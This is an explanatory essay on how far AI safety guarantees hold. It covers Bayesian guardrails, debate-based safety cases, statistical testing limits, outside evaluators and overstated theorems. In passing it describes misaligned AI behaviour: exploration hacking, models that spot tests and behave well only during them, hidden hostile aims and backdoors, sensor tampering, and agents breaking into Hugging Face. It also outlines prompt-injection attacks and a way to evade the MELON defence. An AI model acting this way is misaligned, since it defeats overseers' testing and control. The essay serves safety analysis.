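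### Average risk and cautious bounds

Suppose an AI that runs a chemical plant proposes speeding up a pump. Under theory A, the pipes are sound and the chance of a leak is one in a million. Under theory B, a joint has corroded and the chance is 5%. Given the data so far, A is 99% likely to be true and B 1%. The average risk is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.05%. That is a sensible figure for a bet, but it is a hundred times too low if B is true. A cautious guardrail uses the highest risk among the theories that are still plausible, here 5%, which doesn't understate the risk under either theory.

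The simpler of Bengio and colleagues' two rules for choosing the plausible theories applies when the data are independent draws from an unchanging source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's weight by its chance of harm, then uses the chance of harm from the theory with the largest product. Here it picks B, whose product is about 500 times A's. If the true theory is on the list with some prior weight, it outweighs every other theory after enough data, though the theorem doesn't specify how much. If the guardrail still picks a different theory, that theory has a larger product despite its smaller weight, so its chance of harm must be higher than the true theory's.

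An agent's data are rarely independent, because its choices affect what it sees next. The guardrail for this case ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. Its bound is the highest chance of harm under any theory it keeps. In the plant, the guardrail keeps B if α is 1% or less. If the designers set α at 2%, the guardrail drops B and the bound falls to one in a million.

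Under this rule, the bound provably holds at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as α is less than δ times the true theory's prior weight. This is because data produced by the true theory seldom count heavily against it, and the chance that the theory's weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If A and B each started at 50%, setting α at 2% gives a guaranteed probability of just under 96%, taken over the data that the true theory could have produced.

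The designers don't know which theory is true, so they don't know its prior weight. If the list of theories is finite, they can safely use the smallest weight on it, but this can make the guardrail very cautious. Bengio and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated machine that exploded if a reward exceeded a threshold. An agent chose up to 25 times among ten actions, whose rewards depended on a hidden string of ten zeros and ones. All 1,024 possible strings had equal prior weight, so 95% confidence would require α to be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

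The guardrail blocked almost every action when α was close to zero, but when α was close to one it blocked few, and the machine often exploded. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The cautious rule therefore showed little practical advantage in this test, even though the true theory was always on the list.

### When the true theory is missing

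Suppose the chance of a leak is really 20% because a valve at the plant jams at high pump speeds. Neither theory includes the valve, so 0.0005 and 0.05 are both too low, and no choice of α helps. More data may not help either, because if the pump has always run slowly, every reading so far may fit theory A.

When the true theory is missing and the data are independent, the weight moves to whichever theories best match the data overall, which may not be the best theories about harm. If A gives each ordinary reading a probability 1% higher than B does, then 1,000 readings raise the odds in favour of A by a factor of about 21,000, even if none of the readings is related to leaks.

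The weights may also never settle. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair, but the only two theories with any prior weight are biased in opposite directions. Suppose one puts the chance of heads at 60% and the other at 40%. Each head multiplies the odds for the 60% theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 flips, a surplus of 100 heads or tails is typical, which gives odds of about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1 in favour of one of the two false theories. The lead keeps switching between them as the flips continue.

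Designers can reduce this risk by including more theories, but each one then gets less weight. Suppose they include every computer program as a theory and halve the weight for each extra bit of length. A true theory only 100 bits long starts with a weight of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so 95% confidence requires α to be below about 4 × 10⁻³². The guardrail then has to check theories with almost no support, and some of these probably predict disaster whatever the agent does.

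Data can't always distinguish between the theories that matter, even when the true one is among them. One theory might predict when harm occurs and another when the sensors *record* harm. As long as the sensors work, they make the same predictions, so no amount of data favours either theory. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories and treating tampering with the sensors as a harm in itself, so that the guardrail can block the first attempt.

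### Convergence and its speed

Computers can't weigh a vast number of theories exactly, so a program has to estimate the result. An *asymptotic guarantee* is a proof that an estimate becomes correct as data or computation grows without limit. For any margin of error, there is some amount of data or computation after which the estimate stays within that margin. The proof needn't specify that amount, so it doesn't limit how wrong the estimate can be when the program stops.

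Suppose a program explores theories in small random steps, and the plausible ones form two clusters of equal weight. The chance of harm is zero in one cluster and 10% in the other, so the correct average is 5%. At each step the program has a one-in-a-billion chance of crossing between them. If it starts in the harmless cluster and runs for a million steps, it has a 99.9% chance of never leaving, in which case its estimate is exactly zero and looks perfectly stable. The asymptotic guarantee is still true, because the program would converge on 5% if it ran forever.

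A *convergence rate* bounds the error after a given amount of computation. If someone proves that the chance of crossing is one in a billion in each direction, the operator knows that the program needs about two billion steps before its position barely depends on where it started, and that a million steps are far too few. The rate must include actual numbers, because a proof that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n gives no bound if the constant is unknown.

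Bengio and colleagues prove that the weights converge but not how fast. They do note that the logarithm of the odds favouring the true theory over a rival grows, on average, by a fixed amount per observation, and that this amount depends on how much the two theories' predictions differ. For rare accidents the amount is tiny. If the true accident rate is one in 100,000, the rival predicts one in a million, and the two theories otherwise agree, it takes about 330,000 observations to raise the odds against the rival by a typical factor of 100.

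### Honesty through debate

The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) chose honesty and asymptotic guarantees as its initial focus. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses "asymptotic guarantee" in a somewhat different sense, to mean an argument that a model which performs well enough in training must be approximately aligned with its developers' intentions. The paper sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on such an argument.

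The training is a debate between two AI systems. One breaks its answer to a question into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. They follow a single line of argument until a simulated human judge can settle the last claim. If both debaters had unlimited computing power and played perfectly, debate could in theory let a judge with limited time settle questions that would take exponentially long to check. Real systems have limited computing power, so a dishonest debater might win with an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

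| Claim | What needs a proof | What needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best play | That efficient models can play this well | That training has levelled off, and that the models aren't avoiding winning strategies |
| At that level of play, few answers are wrong | That debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | That examining every argument leads to the truth, and that judges make few systematic errors |
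| The error rate stays low in use | Nothing further in the sketch | That training continues during use and works as intended |
| This error rate can't lead to a disaster | A calculation of how many bad actions to expect | How many bad actions a disaster would take |

The most serious gap is *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids certain winning strategies so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out. They also assume, without offering evidence, that small changes in the debaters' probabilities don't alter the final answer. In earlier experiments, debate made judges more accurate when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but this hadn't carried over to debates where that advantage was small or absent.

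The sketch covers only a slightly superhuman research agent inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. A second copy, which can't run code, answers the developers' questions and needs its own version of the argument. The sketch excludes questions that involve value judgements. It also excludes settings where a few errors could be catastrophic, because retraining would come too late.

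An average error rate isn't enough to support the last claim in the table, because errors can cluster, like the robot arm's dangerous contacts. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 1%, and sabotaging the research takes 50 bad actions. The agent would average 10 errors per run, but it could make 50 in every fifth run and none in the others. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error is as harmful as it can be, and they rely on the resets to stop errors from accumulating across runs. The developer would also need a limit on errors in each run to rule out such clusters. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques".

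### LawZero's Scientist AI

Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is developing a Bayesian system called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety argument for the system's central part, a predictor that estimates the posterior probability of statements. The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A guardrail withholds an answer when the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the risk of a specified harm too much.

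The main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that adds more than a permitted amount of risk even with the guardrail in place. It groups predictors into bands by their training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under training's random starting settings, and let C be the largest factor by which training can multiply any band's dangerous share. Throughout training, the dangerous share of every band is then at most C × R, and so is the overall chance of a dangerous predictor.

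The proof takes a few lines. The difficulty is that nobody can directly compute R or C in practice, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. If R is one in a billion, the bound is one in a million when C is 1,000, but it rises to 100% when C is a billion, which guarantees nothing.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users, and its guardrail wrongly approves 100 replies to each, making 10,000 errors. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction of predictors that make all of them is only 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, but nearly all of the effect in the illustration comes from it. If one false belief about depression causes all 10,000 errors, the share could be close to 1%. Bengio and colleagues also argue that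 C is small because training gives no direct reward for causing harm. Adversarial testing could refute the claim that R is small, but they accept that it couldn't establish it.

The theorem also measures danger by the posterior, so a predictor that leads people into a hazard the posterior misses doesn't count as dangerous. *AI and World Models* (2026) makes a related point about "Engineer AI", a proposed counterpart that would prove safety properties of devices. Such proofs depend on the world, so Engineer AI would depend on a world model, as Scientist AI does. Bengio and colleagues require at least one candidate model of the world to be correct, and support this by allowing computer programs of any length as candidates. They assume, rather than prove, that the trained predictor converges to the posterior on the questions people ask it. After any finite amount of training, it may still be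 overconfident on some rare questions.

LawZero's public announcement of the work, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), accurately describes the paper as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". The announcement's title makes a much stronger claim. It states as fact what the paper argues is likely, and the proposed design still has only a list of requirements for its data-preparation method.

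### Guarantee or estimate?

The best reason to call these results guarantees is that every guarantee has assumptions. The cautious Bayesian bound assumes that the list of theories includes the true one and gives it enough weight. Given that assumption, the 2024 bound for dependent data holds at every moment with a stated probability, which is more than many engineering claims offer. It also accounts for several theories, whereas an ordinary proof would rely on one.

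But that assumption is harder to check than the robot arm's limit of 1.6 m/s, because no measurement shows that a list of theories is complete. Operators can check whether events that a predictor rates at 1% happen about one time in a hundred. For harms rated at one in a million, the same check would take millions of comparable cases, so the prior matters most for the rare disasters that people most want to rule out.

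A simpler reason to call asymptotic results without a rate "estimates" is that the theorem doesn't limit the error in the number the operator sees. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists the practicality of asymptotic and formal proofs as a subject of wide disagreement, and notes that advocates consider such proofs necessary for sufficient safety. Even if the advocates are right, the plant's operator needs to know whether the number on the screen is a guarantee or an estimate. "If A or B is true, the chance of a leak is at most 5%" is a guarantee, while "The chance of a leak is 0.05%" is an estimate and would still be one if the program had finished its calculation.

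## How much confidence can testing and safety cases give?

Testing doesn't require a world model or a prior. Developers run a system many times, count the failures, and use the count to calculate an upper bound on its failure rate. If there are no failures, a simple formula gives the bound.

Suppose each reply from a chatbot has the same chance p of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance that n replies in a row are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, since a chatbot with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

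p ≈ 3/n.

A company that tests 10,000 replies and finds them all harmless can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.0003. If its chatbot answers 100 million queries a day, this bound still allows 30,000 harmful replies a day. To lower the bound to an average of one a day, the company would need 300 million harmless test replies. If one of the original 10,000 replies is harmful, the bound rises to about 0.00047. If the company then fixes the fault, it has to restart the count from zero, because the earlier replies came from a different version of the model.

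If a self-driving car has driven a million miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below three per million miles, but only about 63% confident that it is below one per million.

### One failure in a billion

Some systems must be far more reliable than that. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the usual requirement for critical computer-controlled systems at less than one failure in a billion demands. If the requirement is one failure in a billion hours, the 3/n rule calls for three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would cut this to 342 years.

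In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli showed that statistical testing would take far too long to quantify the reliability of such software. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using a Bayesian argument. If an assessor initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another t hours is only 50%. To be 99% sure of one year without a failure, the assessor would need 99 years of failure-free testing.

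Redundancy could reduce the number of tests needed, but the calculation depends on components failing independently. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if two components each fail at most once in n uses, and they fail independently, both fail together at most once in n² uses. Two chatbot filters that each miss one dangerous reply in 1,000 would then both miss only one in a million, and a few thousand dangerous test replies would be enough to check each filter. But if 5% of the replies that get past one filter also get past the other, both miss one in 20,000, which is fifty times worse. Butler and Finelli objected that experiments can't establish independence at very low failure rates. Measuring how often both filters fail together would again take millions of tests.

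A chatbot that answers 100 million queries a day produces three billion replies in a month, but users receive them before anyone has counted the failures. Someone also has to judge every reply, and the developer may replace the model before the count is finished.

Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that testing isn't enough and that engineers also need a near-complete understanding of how a critical system works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning at present. They would trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler guards that engineers can assess by ordinary methods. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that testing isn't enough, but they want to supply the missing understanding through a world model. Bloomfield and Rushby call these "guaranteed safe AI" proposals "speculative". Dalrymple and colleagues cite the history of bridges to support their approach. About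 a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later brought failures below 0.4% per decade. These figures support the value of theory, but engineers had a good theory of steel and stone before they could calculate with it, and nobody has an equivalent for large neural networks.

### When tests differ from use

Large samples can still miss rare problems. The researcher Joshua Clymer, quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, warns of failures that are too rare to appear in evaluations but common enough to occur in deployment. Suppose one query in a million makes a model turn hostile to the user. A test of 10,000 queries has about a 1% chance of including such a query. If the deployed model receives 100 million queries a day, it would turn hostile about 100 times a day.

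The 3/n rule also assumes that test queries come from the same population as real ones. Attackers break this assumption by searching for queries that testers missed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They add that someone could give a model a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. *Red-teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, can reveal faults, but testers can't use a failed attempt to estimate how many remain.

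If a dangerous model can detect tests and behaves well whenever it does, it is as likely as a safe model to give 10,000 harmless replies in testing, or even 10 million. The bound still holds for behaviour in tests, but it gives no information about behaviour in use.

For some questions, the relevant sample size is the number of models trained rather than the number of replies tested. Suppose training sometimes produces a model with a hidden hostile aim that it acts on only in rare circumstances. A billion replies from one model are then a single trial of the training process. Even if a company had trained 20 models and could be certain that none had such an aim, the 95% upper bound on the probability that the next one has it would be about 14%. That bound also assumes the next model is no different in kind from the last 20.

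### Doubt about the argument

People may use a safety argument to claim a much smaller risk than any test could show, but the claim is then only as reliable as the argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg made this point about rare catastrophes in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). The overall risk is a weighted average of the risk calculated in the argument and the risk people would have believed without it. The first is weighted by the chance that the argument is sound, and the second by the chance that it is not.

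Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million risk of disaster. There is a 1% chance that the argument is unsound, and in that case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is

0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001,

or about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the developer's figure. The table shows how the result changes with each number.

| Risk the argument claims | Chance it is unsound | Risk if it is unsound | Overall risk |
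|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1% | 1% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 920,000 |

Cutting the claimed risk a thousandfold makes almost no difference, because nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong. Checking the argument helps much more, as does evidence that the system would be fairly safe even if the argument were wrong.

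In *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, Gwern collects anecdotes about mathematics, including a remark attributed to Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*, that most new results were true but perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. Gwern's summary is that flawed proofs usually have true conclusions. Safety arguments may not be like that, because mathematicians tend to try to prove things they already have good reason to believe, while a company that wants to release a model has other reasons to conclude that it is safe. If safety arguments did follow the same pattern, the last row of the table would be realistic.

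Checking only part of an argument can also create false confidence. Gwern quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, whom a colleague asked to check a calculation of the chance that the first atomic bomb test would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming found the arithmetic apparently correct, but he didn't know whether the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen were right, since nobody could run experiments at the energies involved. The colleague replied that he had wanted Hamming to check the arithmetic, not the physics.

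### What a safety case adds

A safety case puts the whole argument for a system's safety in writing, including the parts that nobody can prove. It starts with a claim about the system, divides this into smaller claims, and supports each with evidence. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* traces the practice to industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and stresses that a case covers one operational context. UK AISI's sketch of a safety case based on debate is an example.

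Suppose a hospital wants to try a medical chatbot for three months, and its safety case claims that at most one reply in 1,000 will be dangerous. The case might rest on four smaller claims:

- Reviewers found no dangerous replies among 10,000 test replies.
- The reviewers recognise at least half of all dangerous replies.
- The test questions resemble those that patients will ask.
- The hospital will run the same model with the same settings.

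The test alone gives a bound of 3 in 10,000. If reviewers miss half of the dangerous replies, the bound doubles to 6 in 10,000, which still meets the target. The hospital can check the second claim by mixing known dangerous replies into the reviewers' work. It can also compare the test questions with real ones, but whether they are similar enough is a matter of judgement.

A safety case is therefore not a proof. If a proof's premises are true, its conclusion must be true too, and no new information can change that. In the hospital's safety case, all the evidence could be accurate and the conclusion still false, because patients may ask about a new drug that the test questions never mentioned. Discovering one such gap can undo the argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) accordingly calls safety cases "defensible" arguments.

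Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing safety cases, makes searching for reasons to doubt the case part of the work. Writers record each doubt, called a *defeater*, in the case itself. They must then refute it, change the argument, or accept it as a residual doubt and explain why the remaining risk is tolerable. Confidence depends on how thoroughly they have searched for defeaters as well as on how much evidence they have. They also assess how well the evidence distinguishes the claim from its denial. By that standard, 10,000 harmless replies are strong evidence against an ordinary fault that affects one reply in 1,000, because a model with that fault would pass the test only about once in 22,000 attempts. But the same replies are no evidence against a model that recognises tests and behaves harmlessly only during them.

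*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the worry that asking people to argue that a system is safe encourages motivated reasoning. Clymer expects most of the benefit to come from clearer thinking among researchers, which can happen even if the final document convinces nobody outside the company. Recording defeaters reduces the danger of motivated reasoning only if the people looking for them have an interest in finding them. The hospital could, for example, pay a separate team for every serious doubt that the authors can't answer.

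### How developers state their conclusions

OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in September 2026, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

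The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model. They recommend tracking whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that would block further progress, and keeping tamper-proof records of agents' activity. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, also lists written dissents, approval by senior leaders and an account of residual risk. He considers the guidelines a good list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. His doubt is reasonable, because a safety case needs a claim about how much risk remains after precautions, and a list of precautions doesn't establish that.

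By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release. According to the post, OpenAI can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on restricting what models can reach. The post describes the result as "greater confidence", which compares it with earlier practice but doesn't give a level of risk.

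Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closer to a conventional safety case. Its section on misalignment sets out eight claims. It rates the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and calls unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive "very unlikely". If such misalignment does exist, the report rates catastrophic harm from it as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report also lists ways it could be wrong, including that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

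Readers can attach very different numbers to a phrase like "very unlikely". The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, uses it for any chance up to 10%, while another reader might take it to mean 1%. Suppose a model is "very unlikely" to be severely misaligned, and its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent harm if it is. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that the model is severely misaligned and the safeguards fail is up to 4% on the IPCC's reading and 0.4% on the other.

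How the claims combine is also unclear. Anthropic supports "very unlikely" with four weaker claims, based on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training, the particular training used, and its alignment tests. Two of these support "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of misalignment start at even, and that each "unlikely" argument alone would reduce the chance to 10% and each "somewhat unlikely" argument alone to 30%. If the four are independent, together they reduce it to about 0.2%. If they all depend on the same mistaken assumption about how misaligned models behave, the combined figure could be no better than 10%, or the assumption could undermine all four. If a model hides its aims in tests, its predecessors might have done the same, so the claim that the arguments are independent needs its own evidence.

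Bloomfield and Rushby would count a verbal rating as assurance only if it came with a justified limit on how often failures occur. That standard may be too strict for an event that has never happened, where giving an exact number could imply knowledge that nobody has. A range, such as "between 0.1% and 2% over the next year", would show the uncertainty and still be specific enough for readers to dispute.

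### Making the ratings checkable

Nobody can check a rating of catastrophic risk by waiting for catastrophes, so evaluators have to test the smaller claims that support it. OpenAI engaged four outside assessors in November 2026, and its agreement with one of them, Apollo Research, covers claims of this kind. According to Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers, whether strong tests bring out subversion, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. For example, one confirmed attempt during internal use would refute the claim that there have been none.

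A company that knows of no attempts can conclude little from this unless it also knows how many its monitors miss. Suppose it plants 300 staged attempts among its records and the monitors catch all of them. By the 3/n rule, the monitors miss at most 1% of such attempts. If they then find nothing in a million real sessions, attempts occur in at most about three sessions per million. Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. Outsiders could check these figures if the company published the number of sessions and staged attempts, and how it made the staged ones. The calculation fails if real attempts are harder to spot than staged ones, which is a good reason to let outsiders design the staged ones.

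Ratings are also easier to check when the company commits in advance to a threshold that would change them. The nonprofit METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, had extensive access to private data when it examined Anthropic's claims about automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A reader who saw only the "low" rating would have missed this disagreement about whether a warning was due.

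The value of an outside review depends on what the reviewers could see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers working this way can find gaps in the reasoning but can't detect evidence that the company left out.

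Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team would receive access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. The company argues that it can't publish all the evidence itself because some would help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets. That is a fair reason to rely on outside evaluators, but the public must then trust their judgement. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this problem with METR's separate study of how fast the company's research is accelerating. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check.

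OpenAI's terms are narrower. Zvi reports that its assessors get short engagements with an agreed scope. He also reports that three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired said this structure makes it easy to hide things. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess, so readers can see which parts of the safety case they have to take on trust.

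## How do research papers overclaim what they have proved?

Research papers usually print their theorems and proofs, so outsiders can check them without asking a company for access. But someone who reads only the title and abstract may conclude much more than the theorem supports, even if the proof is correct.

Romer (2015), in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth*, calls one version of this problem *mathiness*, a mixture of words and symbols that looks like mathematical theory but leaves room for slippage between the words and the symbols, and between theory and evidence. His example of good practice is Robert Solow's theory of growth, in which "capital" is a variable in the equations and also refers to machines and buildings that people can observe. He contrasts it with a later model by McGrattan and Prescott, which adds an input called "location" that has no unit of measurement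 and refers to nothing anyone could observe.

Romer doesn't count honest mistakes as mathiness. He mentions a proof by Robert Lucas that works only if a certain fraction is below 1, although a formula on the same page implies that it is above 1. He writes that anyone who does mathematics knows how easy such slips are, and he is more worried that no reviewer noticed. He fears that readers who have wasted enough time on mathiness will stop taking mathematical papers seriously, and that authors will then have no reason to write careful ones.

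*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes "spurious theorems", which authors add to give experimental results more authority, even though the theorems don't support the main claims. Lipton recalls an experienced colleague telling him that a paper needed more equations, because equations tend to convince reviewers of a paper's depth. Steinhardt gives an example from one of his own papers, which discussed "staged strong Doeblin chains" even though they had little to do with the algorithm he was proposing.

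They also criticise claims that are neither clearly formal nor clearly informal. One paper says that certain solutions are "likely" to have an error "very close" to the best possible. Without a specific theorem, nobody can check how likely this is or how close the error would be.

### The Adam optimiser

Lipton and Steinhardt's most prominent example is Adam, an algorithm for training neural networks that Kingma and Ba published in 2015. Heilman and Mohanty (2026) report in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* that the 2015 paper has nearly 250,000 citations. It included a theorem that Adam's average loss approaches that of the best fixed answer on *convex* problems, which are roughly bowl-shaped and have no false valleys. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019), which first appeared in 2018, showed that the theorem is false.

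The counterexample has a single number x, which must stay between −1 and 1. In one version, the slope of the loss is 3 at every third step and −1 at the other two. The slopes add up to 1 over each cycle, so the best answer is x = −1. Ordinary gradient descent moves against each slope in proportion to its size. In each cycle it moves three units left and two right, so it approaches −1.

Adam also divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared slopes. Suppose this average gives the newest squared slope a weight of 90%. When the slope is 3, Adam divides by about 2.9 and moves 1.05 units left. The large slope then fades from the average, so Adam divides the next two steps by only 1.31 and 1.04, and moves 0.76 and 0.97 units right. The net movement is 0.68 units to the right in every cycle, and Adam ends up at x = 1, the worst possible answer. (The unit is the basic step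 size, which shrinks over time.)

Kingma and Ba's proof assumed that the effective step size never grows, but here it grows whenever the large slope fades. Reddi and colleagues constructed similar examples for the settings people typically use. Heilman and Mohanty have since extended the result to every fixed setting, with slopes no steeper than 3, and to popular variants such as AdamW and Muon.

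The counterexample changed the theory much more than the practice. The developers of BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used Adam or AdamW with settings that Reddi and colleagues' result covers. Reddi and colleagues proposed a repair called AMSGrad, which divides by the largest running average so far, but Heilman and Mohanty report that Adam still appears to be more widely used. AMSGrad's convergence proof also had a gap, which Tran and Le (2019) found and repaired in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*.

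The error in the theorem did little harm to people who trained neural networks, because training a network isn't a convex problem and they could see that Adam worked. The counterexample is a convex problem, so it doesn't show that Adam fails on networks. It also relies on fixing Adam's settings first. Someone can then construct a problem on which Adam doesn't converge, whatever the settings, but Heilman and Mohanty cite results showing that some settings make Adam converge if the problem is fixed first. A false theorem about safety could do more damage, because users can see whether a network has learned its task but not whether it will cause a rare disaster.

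### How authors overstate a theorem

Papers often prove something about a simplified model and present it as a fact about the deployed system. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) offers "formal safety guarantees" for AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. Its system asks what the user wants, turns the answer into a precise specification, and proves that a policy restricting the agent complies with it. Suppose a user wants patient records kept private, but the specification only forbids emailing them. The agent could then paste the records into a shared calendar and still comply with the specification. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns that blocking individual unsafe actions may still leave the whole task unsafe.

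Authors can also leave an important assumption to an appendix. An abstract might state that a filter misses at most 1% of attacks, while only the appendix states the assumption that attackers never see the filter's responses. A company that reads only the abstract might use the filter on a public website, where attackers can see its responses and try again until something works. Authors can also present an average as a guarantee about each case, which can be badly wrong, as the earlier example of patients under 25 showed.

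A bound may also be too loose to rule out anything important. *Lumos* (2025) gives certified ranges for how often two small language models respond safely to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For one prompt, one model's range is 3.75% to 94.74%, so it could be safe almost always or almost never. For another prompt, the other model's range is 0% to 20.87%, which shows that it usually responds unsafely. Lumos reports both ends of each range, so readers can see which certificates are informative.

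### Two papers with strong titles

*MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a "provable" defence against *prompt injection*, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) presents a method for "certified safe" text generation. The table compares the parts of each paper.

| Part of the paper | Zhu and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
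|---|---|---|
| Title | "Provable" defence | "Certified Safe" generation |
| Abstract | Better benchmark results than other defences; no mention of a proof | A high-probability upper bound on safety risk |
| Theory | Error bounds for a group of detectors | A bound on a classifier's average risk score |
| Assumptions easily missed | Detectors err independently; attacks score above the threshold on average | The classifier recognises harm; future requests resemble the calibration requests |
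| Experiments | One detector against four kinds of attack | The classifier's scores on two sets of harmful requests |

MELON runs the agent twice on the same retrieved material, once with the user's request and once with a neutral one, such as summarising the text. If the agent attempts similar tool calls in both runs, such as sending money to the same account, the calls probably came from the retrieved material, so MELON stops the agent.

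Zhu and colleagues' theoretical analysis averages the scores of n detectors, each with a different neutral request. If the expected score for an attack is 0.7 and the alarm threshold is 0.5, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of missing the attack to exp(−2n × 0.2²). With 100 detectors, that is e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. (The paper gives 0.018%, apparently an arithmetic slip.) But the experiments used only one detector, for which the same formula gives a limit of 92%.

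Hoeffding's inequality also requires the scores to be independent, a condition that Zhu and colleagues don't mention. All 100 detectors would use the same language model to examine the same text, so a text that gets past one might get past most of them. The attack's expected score also has to be above the threshold. Zhu and colleagues studied 66 attacks that got past MELON and found that about 73% worked through the agent's written reply, for example by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON compares only tool calls, so its expected score for these attacks would probably be low. Adding detectors would then make MELON more likely to miss them.

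The theory doesn't prove that the tested system stops attacks, but the experiments support the narrower claim that MELON was effective in tests. With GPT-4o as the agent, the average success rate of attacks fell from 16.06% to 0.24%, although the share of users' tasks that the agent completed under attack also fell, from 69% to 59%. The attacks were general ones from earlier work. An attacker who knows how MELON works might write an instruction that applies only if the user has asked about hotels, hoping that the agent will ignore it in the neutral run.

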